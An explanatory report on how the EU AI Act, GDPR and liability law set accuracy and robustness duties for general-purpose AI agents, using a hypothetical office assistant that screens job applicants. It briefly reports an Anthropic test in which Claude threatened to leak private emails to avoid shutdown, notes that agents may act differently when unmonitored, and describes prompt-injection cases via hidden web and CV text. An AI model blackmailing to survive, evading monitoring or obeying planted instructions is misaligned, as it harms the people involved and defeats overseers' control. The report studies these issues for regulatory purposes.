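# Legal duties of accuracy and robustness for open-ended AI agents

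## What an open-ended agent is, and what accuracy and robustness usually mean

Several laws require AI systems, or the data they handle, to be accurate, robust or safe. The European Union's AI Act sets such requirements for AI in sensitive uses, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be correct. Product liability and negligence law compensates people harmed by unsafe products or careless conduct. Most of these rules judge a system against its purpose. This works for a credit-scoring model, which does one thing, but less well for a general-purpose agent, an AI system that uses tools to take sequences of actions toward whatever goal a user gives it. Nobody fixes the agent's task in advance, so regulators and courts need another standard, and they are only beginning to settle on one.

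### How an agent works

An agent combines a model with ordinary software that lets it use tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The software gives the model a goal, a list of tools with a description of each, and a record of the work so far. A tool may be a web search, a mailbox, a payment service or a terminal for running code. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format that the software can read. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model. This loop runs until the model produces a final reply, a person stops it, or it reaches a limit on time or cost. Most agents also have a memory, a store of notes on earlier tasks and the user's preferences, from which the software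 adds relevant entries to the record.

EU law has no separate category for open-ended AI agents. The European Commission notes on its AI Act help pages that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently, though most agree that an agent must take input from its environment and act in ways that may affect that environment. The Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model broad enough to cover agents.

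Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, are a current example. Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer, which the user can open and inspect, and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. It learns the user's preferences from feedback. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, and during that time it can read from the user's apps but not change anything in them. An action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and held it for his approval.

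OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, presents dots as agents for handling everything. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced their arrival in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in December 2026, gives examples ranging from watching apartment listings to rearranging volunteers' shifts and starting a refund request for a television whose price has since dropped. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents for single jobs such as procurement or invoice processing. Buyers of an ordinary dot get no definition of what it is responsible for, whereas Riley reports that in the pilots for the specialist agents, OpenAI's engineers help the customer define each agent's responsibilities.

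### Accuracy

A credit-scoring model takes facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and repayment history, and predicts whether the applicant will repay. The lender trains the model on past loans whose outcomes it knows, but holds some back as a labelled test set, in which each case comes with its correct answer, the label. Engineers define accuracy as the share of test cases the model gets right. A model that gets 9,100 of 10,000 right has an accuracy of 91%.

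Accuracy can mislead even in this case. If 9,500 of those 10,000 borrowers repaid, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be 95% accurate but identify no defaulters. Engineers therefore also report other measures, such as the share of defaulters the model identifies and the share of its default predictions that are correct. They still calculate all of these measures by comparing the model's predictions with the same labels.

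### Robustness

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep performing acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components change or go wrong. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) separate research on ordinary changes from research on deliberate attacks. An ordinary change might be a hospital's new X-ray machine. Its images differ slightly from the old ones, and a model trained on the old ones may make more errors. Noise in the data can have the same effect. So can the model's own influence, as when a film recommender changes people's tastes and therefore the data it receives later. In an attack, someone deliberately alters an input to change the output. With images, small pixel changes that a person may be unable to see can be enough.

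Engineers test robustness to ordinary changes and to attacks in different ways. For an ordinary change, they collect data from the new conditions and compare accuracy before and after. The result is an average, so a flaw that chance would expose once in 10,000 cases barely changes it. But an attacker who finds that flaw can use it every time, so for attacks engineers test the worst case. They check whether the output for an input x stays the same for every altered input x + δ, where δ is any change up to a chosen size ε. The AI Act also separates ordinary changes from attacks. Nolte and colleagues read its robustness duty as covering unintentional causes of failure and its cybersecurity duty as covering deliberate ones.

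The line between accuracy and robustness is harder to draw for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first trial, in 2025, lost money. With improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. The 2025 models are out of date, but the failure is still hard to classify. The system had new customers, and customers in these trials found inventive ways to talk the agent into bad deals, but no component had broken and nobody had hacked the system.

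Other cases are plainly attacks. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a website with hidden instructions that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. Engineers call this prompt injection. It works because the record that the loop sends back to the model contains both the user's instructions and any text the tools have fetched, and the model may follow instructions in the fetched text as if the user had given them.

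### Why both need a reference

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. Some agent tasks have one, such as entering the amount on an invoice or writing a program that must pass certain tests. Developers can score an agent on a set of such tasks much as a lender scores a credit model. Other tasks have no such answer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so that no single decision is unambiguously correct. Many everyday requests combine both kinds of task. If a dot finds apartments for its owner, anyone can check whether the rent is within budget, but only the owner can judge whether the apartments are suitable.

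A score on checkable tasks is also a weak guide to performance on other tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that researchers describe agents' competence as jagged, meaning that agents match or exceed humans on some tasks and fail dramatically on others. Errors can also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them, it will finish a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time (0.99^50). Real agents often find and fix their own mistakes, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed. Still, the accuracy figure a provider reports depends heavily on whether it measures accuracy per step or per task.

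Robustness requires less to be specified in advance than accuracy does. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it arguably the best suited to agents of the AI Act's performance measures, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change and presupposes no fixed standard. This seems only partly right, since someone still has to specify which behaviour should stay the same, and under which changes. A credit score should change when the applicant's income halves, but not when their address appears in a different format. An office agent should change course when its user adds a deadline, but not when a web page contains an order to forward the user's mail. The credit model's task determines which changes should matter, while for the agent this depends on what the user wanted and whose instructions count.

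Alignment evaluations use another reference, the limits that a model's developers and users intend. They test whether the model stays within those limits as it pursues its goals, not whether it is capable of reaching them. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked inside a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company's leaders planned to shut the agent down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. A measure of progress towards the goal would not register this as a failure, because staying online served the goal, and an agent that made the same threat in every run would count as stable. The threat counts as a failure only because someone has specified that blackmail is out of bounds.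 Alignment evaluations can also mislead, because agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise.

### An office assistant sold for any task

A hypothetical company sells an office assistant under its own name in Europe and the United States. The assistant is a general-purpose agent, advertised as able to help with "any task". One customer, an employer, connects it to the company mailbox and has it read several hundred job applications and return a shortlist. Another customer lets it control the heating, oven and front-door lock at home. The seller did not specifically plan for or prohibit either use.

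Lawyers already discuss similar cases. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news site, considers a company whose staff use Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, to screen CVs, and supposes that Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids this. The seller of the hypothetical assistant has no such policy.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the AI Act's definitions. The seller is the provider, because it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The employer is a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The household customer is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the sales materials and statements (including advertising), and the technical documentation. The Act defines a system's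 performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a tester has little to measure against when the purpose is "any task".

The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could foresee. The broader concept in product liability law is reasonably foreseeable use, which covers any use the maker should expect, whether or not the maker intended or permitted it.

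### Three legal routes

The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as employment, or in certain regulated products. The provider must make sure that a high-risk system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. "Accuracy" here is broader than the measure engineers use and covers how well a system performs the task its provider designed it for.

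None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client note from the law firm White & Case. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

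According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models under the Act, and national market surveillance authorities enforce its rules on AI systems. But if one company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office also supervises the system, with exceptions that include law enforcement and financial institutions. Which authority supervises the office assistant may therefore depend on whether its seller built the underlying model or bought it. Verdict reports that people who suspect a breach can already use a complaint tool.

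The GDPR applies for as long as an organisation handles personal data, and a person can complain without having suffered any loss. Its accuracy principle requires personal data to be correct, and up to date where necessary, given the purpose of the processing. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for the shortlist is primarily the employer. National data protection authorities enforce it, in response to a complaint or on their own initiative. They can order an organisation to correct or erase data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The people concerned can also go to court. The assistant's average accuracy matters much less under the GDPR. If it records that an applicant has no degree when she has one, she can demand a correction, however well it did on the other applications.

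Compensation rules apply after harm has occurred. If the assistant leaves the oven on and the kitchen burns, an injured person can sue, and a court decides whether the maker or somebody else must pay. In a product liability claim, the court asks whether the product was defective, and in the EU the claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. In a negligence claim, it asks whether the maker, or perhaps the customer, took reasonable care. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States these rules are mostly state law, and courts develop them case by case. Claimants there can allege a design defect, which is a flaw that makes the whole product line legally unsafe, as opposed to a fault in one unit or a missing warning. The uses the maker planned for do not settle such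 a claim, because a court can ask whether a company that advertises help with any task should have expected somebody to connect an oven.

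## When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's accuracy and robustness duty applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider of the office assistant first has to work out whether its product is one. Under Article 6, that depends largely on what the provider intends the system for, which is an awkward test to apply to a product sold for general use.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026). The draft is not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are very likely to follow the draft, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to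 *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December, so the May draft remains the Commission's latest reading.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The product route in Article 6(1) covers an AI system that is a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or that its provider intends as a safety component of such a product. In both cases, the route applies only if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

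The use-case route in Article 6(2) covers systems that their providers intend for one of the uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system that works in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk. For example, Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but according to the European Commission, a tool that answers new employees' questions about company policies falls outside that use.

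The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, even if no one has used it for a high-risk purpose. Human review does not change the classification, because it does not change what the system is for. An office assistant that is high-risk because it screens job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter checks every shortlist.

The assistant connected to the household customer's oven could be high-risk under the product route if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified that a system serving only convenience, user assistance or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An assistant that can leave an oven on might meet that exception. But its seller would also have to intend it as a component of the oven, and the oven would have to need an outside assessment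 on health or safety grounds. The assistant is a separate product that the customer chose to connect, so this use probably does not make it high-risk.

### A product sold for any task

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft cover intended purpose. Paragraph 10 starts from the Act's definition and distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the same paragraph, intended purpose matters both in deciding whether a system is high-risk and in judging whether a high-risk system meets its requirements. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the intended use unambiguously and, if a system has many uses, describe them all.

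Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider's materials describe its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", without restricting its uses or consistently ruling out high-risk ones, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents.

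According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification merely by stating that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote such uses or leave room for them. Any limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment itself, and market surveillance authorities supervise it.

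This gives an open-ended agent a purpose in the legal sense, but a very wide one. A seller that promises help with "any task" would have to meet the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness, for every Annex III use that its agent could foreseeably perform. Those uses would include shortlisting applicants, and could include scoring borrowers and marking exams.

### The exemption for minor tasks

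Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the use-case route if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
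- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

In the European Commission's recruitment examples, a provider can exempt a system that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, or organises information from CVs in a searchable database for recruiters. The provider cannot exempt a system that ranks candidates, scores their answers or produces a shortlist, even if a recruiter can override the result. Unlike converting a CV into another format, scoring an applicant's suitability involves a judgement that can determine whether anyone reads the application.

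The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. An agent that compares applicants' histories to judge who would do the job best will usually be profiling them.

The exemption also depends on the tasks that the provider intends the system to perform, and an agent intended for "any task" is not limited to narrow ones. The seller cannot split its assistant into a CV reader, a search tool and a ranking module and claim an exemption for the first two, because the Commission treats an agentic system's linked actions as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Functions that are separable and do not contribute to the decision can still qualify.

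A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept both duties but reduced the information required for registration. Authorities can overrule the provider's assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Responsibility can also move from the seller to a customer. Under Article 25(1) (see paragraph 14 of the draft), another company can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third route applies expressly to general-purpose systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this to mean that a user who puts such a system to a high-risk use may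 take on the provider's obligations.

It is less clear when ordinary use changes the assistant's purpose. An employer that builds a permanent process for screening job applicants around the assistant has fairly obviously given it a new purpose, but a manager who asks it once which of three applicants looks strongest may not have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the distinction.

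Once a customer becomes the provider of a specific system, the original seller is no longer its provider but must still cooperate. A 2026 EU amendment made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the seller must disclose known limitations and failure modes, give targeted technical access for testing and validation, and supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance. The amendment also allows authorities to fine sellers that fail to do this.

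However, these duties do not apply if the seller has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### The office assistant under three sets of terms

Suppose first that the seller advertises help with "any task" and excludes nothing. An agent with mailbox access can easily screen job applications, and the seller should expect some employers to try it, so under paragraph 12 the agent is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The seller is its provider, and the employer is a deployer with separate duties. Screening applicants does not make the employer the provider, because the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the seller also built the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the seller and a national authority supervises the employer.

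If a seller advertises an assistant for "any task" but its terms of service forbid recruitment and every other Annex III use, the assistant probably still counts as high-risk. Customers who read only the advertisement would not learn about the exclusion. If the seller's website also shows a manager using the assistant to process job applications, the exclusion is almost certainly ineffective. Without such an example, the seller has a better argument because it has not promoted recruitment in particular. But the Commission wants limits to be consistent across all materials, and "any task" contradicts the terms.

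In the third version, the seller drops the slogan. Its advertising, instructions, contracts and technical documents all describe an assistant for drafting, scheduling and invoices, and prohibit customers from using it to assess applicants or for other high-risk purposes. The assistant is therefore not high-risk when sold. An employer that sets it up to screen applicants anyway may become its provider, and would then have to show that it is accurate and robust enough for that work.

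The employer may struggle to show this, because the wording that keeps the seller outside the high-risk rules will usually also release it from the duty to cooperate. If the seller had only described a limited set of uses, without ruling out conversion to a high-risk system, it would have had to share its documentation and known failure modes. The employer might instead rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI system used in it to agree in writing on information and technical access. This provision has no similar opt-out, but it is unclear whether it binds a seller that has forbidden the use.

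### Too broad, or too easy to avoid?

Lawyers have criticised paragraph 12 for its breadth. *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could reach both providers and deployers of chatbots and agents.

The Act's text partly supports this criticism. Intended purpose is the use that a provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions recruitment has not clearly specified it. The Act has a separate concept for foreseeable but unintended misuse, and paragraph 12 blurs the two by using foreseeability as evidence of intention. Article 25 also implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until a customer changes their purpose. The burden on sellers could be large, since they might have to document and test a product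 for uses that few customers ever attempt.

But "any task" is itself a claim about use, made in sales materials, which the definition expressly includes. Paragraph 12 also does not make Article 25 redundant, because a customer can still repurpose a system that its seller has properly limited. Nor does the European Commission treat a system as high-risk based on ability alone. In a footnote on recruitment, it explains that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft also excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines requests to influence elections, from the Annex III use on influencing elections.

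These replies seem convincing for a seller that advertises "any task", but they are weaker for one that markets a general office assistant without mentioning recruitment. Paragraph 12 would probably cover that seller too, and treating a use the seller never mentioned as one it intended stretches the definition.

The opposite criticism is that sellers can avoid the rule by rewriting their materials. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm note, advises providers to keep language that promotes high-risk uses out of their materials unless they want to sell a high-risk product. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* (2026) suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use. A seller could follow this advice without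 changing what its agent can do.

Because the Commission insists on consistency, the seller must do more than add a disclaimer. It must stop advertising its agent for everything, though that breadth may be the agent's main attraction. A customer that ignores the limits can become the provider, so the legal duties do not disappear. This is only a partial answer, because a small employer may not realise that it has become a provider and will usually know far less than the seller about how the agent fails.

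Authorities could close much of this gap by testing what the agent does. If the seller's documents forbid using the assistant for recruitment, an authority could give it sample CVs and ask it to rank them. The exclusion is credible if the assistant reliably declines, but compliance suggests that it exists only in the documents. Paragraph 12 does not require such a test, but it makes the system's functions and capabilities relevant, and the chatbot example suggests that the Commission would give weight to a refusal.

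### When the duties begin

Under Regulation 2026/1744, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the use-case route and from 2 August 2028 to those on the product route. The EU postponed the requirements mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The seller of the office assistant therefore has about a year before use of the assistant in recruitment could trigger the accuracy and robustness duty.

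A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. However, a system that the provider intends for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

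This exception suits a machine that stays the same after it is sold better than it suits an agent, because sellers of agents often replace the underlying model, add tools or change how the agent remembers earlier work. Nobody has yet settled which of these changes count as significant. But a new model can alter how an agent performs almost every task, so a seller that installs one after December 2027 would struggle to argue that the design is still the same.

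## The AI Act's accuracy and robustness duty applied to an agent that screens job applicants

From December 2027, a seller that advertises its office assistant for "any task" will probably have to make sure the assistant is accurate and robust enough for recruitment. Suppose a large employer then gives the assistant 1,000 applications for a job, 100 of them from suitable applicants, and asks for a shortlist.

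*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes how screening software usually works. The software extracts facts from each CV and from the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, scores how similar they are and ranks the applicants. A recruiter makes the final decision. A language model can also score applicants directly. A general-purpose agent may extract, score and rank in one pass, so a tester may have no separate scoring component to examine.

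### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the duty in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without giving figures, and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's lifecycle.

The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and explain its aims, give some guidance on the appropriate level of accuracy. They are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU Court of Justice has treated recitals as highly authoritative. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An assistant that is accurate enough for recruitment in 2027 may therefore fall short once better systems are common. CERRE's *Effective Implementation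 of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, treats the meaning of appropriate accuracy as an open question and attributes the difficulty of defining it to the range of techniques and uses that the Act covers.

The Act does not define consistent performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. But some variation is unavoidable, and the Act sets no limit on it. Accuracy can also stay steady while results for individual applicants vary. Suppose the assistant misses 20 of the 100 suitable applicants every time it runs, but a different 20 each time. Whether a particular applicant reaches the shortlist then depends partly on luck.

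Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It was still uncertain in April 2026 whether anyone was developing such benchmarks, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Recital 74 adds that providers should communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements.

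Paragraph 4, the robustness rule, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A two-column CV may reach the model as scrambled text, or a recruiter may give contradictory instructions. Applicants may also use their own agents to write applications, in which case the assistant will read text unlike what its developers tested it on.

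The system must be "as resilient as possible" to such problems, which looks stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. The provider must still take account of the state of the art and balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain, so the system need not be perfect.

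Paragraph 4 suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The assistant's fail-safe could be to pass any application it cannot read to a recruiter instead of rejecting it. The Act regulates whole systems, but most machine-learning research tests models. Nolte and colleagues therefore argue that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. If the component that extracts text garbles 3% of CVs, a better language model may not help those applicants.

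Paragraph 4 also has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a recruiter invites several graduates of one university to interviews. The assistant stores this as a preference and shortlists more of that university's graduates, so the recruiter invites still more of them. Nolte and colleagues take the rule to cover models that update their own parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. It is unclear whether the rule covers an assistant whose model stays fixed while only its stored notes change. But Nolte and colleagues add that feedback loops in fixed models can also reduce accuracy, so a provider may still have to deal with them under paragraph 1.

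Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider must, where appropriate, guard against corrupted training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and theft of confidential information, among other attacks. An applicant attempts such an attack if she hides an instruction in white text on her CV telling the assistant to rank her first.

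Suppose that another applicant designs prompts for a living and includes a sample prompt in his CV. The assistant mistakes it for an instruction and changes the ranking. The technical weakness is the same, but he meant no harm, so on Nolte and colleagues' reading his case falls under robustness and hers under cybersecurity. The robustness duty requires a system to be as resilient as possible, while paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, requires only that it be resilient. They suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers than over faults in their own systems. The result is slightly odd for an agent that reads strangers' documents, because the provider must take more care over the accidental instruction than over the deliberate one.

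Providers also have a shortcut for cybersecurity, but not for accuracy and robustness. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* page, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products should count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.

### What the provider must test and document

Article 15 sets the required result, and Article 9 governs much of the testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use. It must also estimate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

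Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For example, the provider might require 95% confidence that the system finds at least 75% of suitable applicants. A system that found 80 of 100 suitable applicants in the test would narrowly fail, because with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. Because the threshold is set beforehand, the provider cannot lower it after seeing the result, though it can still choose an easy one at the start.

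The provider must also keep technical documentation, whose contents the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists. For the assistant, this would include:

- its intended purpose and what the seller designed it to optimise for;
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why they are appropriate;
- signed and dated test reports;
- the expected accuracy overall, and for specific groups of people on whom employers will use it;
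- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, in most cases, providers assess their own compliance and rely on this documentation to prove it. Punzi and colleagues find that a company that builds a recruitment system on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to obtain the technical information it needs to complete the documentation, though it remains responsible for the finished system.

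The emphasis on process is typical of the high-risk rules. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and classifies 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI, 40 as concerning processes and 20 as concerning documentation. All 18 requirements in Article 9 concern processes, so the provider largely has to work out for itself which risks its system poses.

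### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy is never purely technical. A provider has to choose a metric, decide how to balance it against others, select test data and set a pass mark. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter. Their example is software that detects melanoma, but the same choices arise in recruitment.

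An assistant that rejects all 1,000 applicants scores 90% on accuracy but is useless, like the credit model that predicts repayment for everyone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a program that never detected melanoma could score about as well as a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%.

Two other metrics reveal the problem. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants who are shortlisted. The table compares the assistant that rejects everyone with two hypothetical ones, a cautious assistant that shortlists few people and a generous one that shortlists many.

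| Assistant | Shortlisted | Suitable people shortlisted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | none | 0% |
| Cautious | 50 | 45 | 94% | 90% | 45% |
| Generous | 150 | 80 | 91% | 53% | 80% |

The cautious assistant is the most accurate of the three in the table, yet it rejects more than half of the suitable applicants. An employer with little time for interviews may still prefer it. Applicants would have good reason to prefer the generous one, because plain accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, although a wrongly shortlisted person takes up one of the employer's interviews and a wrongly rejected person loses the chance of a job.

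**The balance between metrics.** A provider can combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the generous assistant scores 0.64 and the cautious one 0.60. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, the same assistants score 0.57 and 0.75, so the cautious one ranks higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that such combined scores make it harder for outsiders to see which errors the provider has decided to tolerate. They suggest reporting the metrics separately, though the provider must then set a minimum score for each.

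A test score predicts future performance only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle. Suppose that 20 of the 100 suitable applicants have foreign degrees. The generous assistant finds 72 of the other 80 but only 8 of these 20, so its recall is 90% for one group and 40% for the other. The overall recall of 80% doesn't show this difference, which is why Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state accuracy for specific groups.

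Recall is also hard to estimate for small groups. With only 20 cases, the true recall for applicants with foreign degrees could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The seller could collect more cases, but it would also have to consider combinations of characteristics, such as older women with foreign degrees. A test set can contain the right share of women, older people and foreign graduates and still include almost nobody who is all three.

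To set the required accuracy, the seller could compare the assistant with human recruiters, but it would have to choose between an average recruiter and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. By the same reasoning, an assistant that rejects applicants without a recruiter seeing their applications needs higher recall than one that only sets the order in which a recruiter reads them. Human review can therefore change how accurate the assistant needs to be, although it does not change whether the assistant is high-risk.

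### How the mix of tasks changes the score

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also mention the proportion of easy and hard cases in test data, which matters especially for agents. When a recruiter asks whether an applicant holds a driving licence, the answer is usually on the CV. It is much harder to judge whether ten years of running a family restaurant have prepared someone to manage a warehouse.

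Suppose the assistant gets 95% of easy tasks right and 60% of hard ones. If hard tasks make up 10% of the test, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If they make up 80%, its accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. With a pass mark of 80%, the assistant passes if hard tasks make up no more than about 43% of the test.

Providers of credit-scoring models have this problem too, but they can at least estimate the mix from past loan applications. A seller of a general-purpose agent often cannot, because each customer decides what to ask it. One employer may use the agent only to check applicants' licences, while another may use it to compare their careers. A declared accuracy of 91.5% could be correct for the seller's test but badly wrong for the second employer.

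The seller can reduce the problem by declaring separate scores for easy and hard tasks, so that each employer can weight them by its own mix of tasks. Article 15(3) leaves room for this, since it refers to "levels" of accuracy in the plural. A seller that declared only the 91.5% score, knowing that many customers would use the assistant mostly for hard comparisons, would be ignoring Recital 74's warning against misleading statements.

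### Whether accuracy fits an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the accuracy requirement is a poor fit for agents, because many agent tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, have no single correct answer. They say the consistency requirement does not help, because testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness, so the same problem arises.

The Act ties accuracy to the task for which the provider designed the system, so it does not require one score for everything an agent can do. The high-risk categories identify particular tasks, and the provider can therefore build separate tests for tasks such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex IV fits this approach less well because it also requires an "overall" level of accuracy in relation to the intended purpose. For an assistant sold for any task, that figure would depend almost entirely on the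 mix of tasks used to calculate it.

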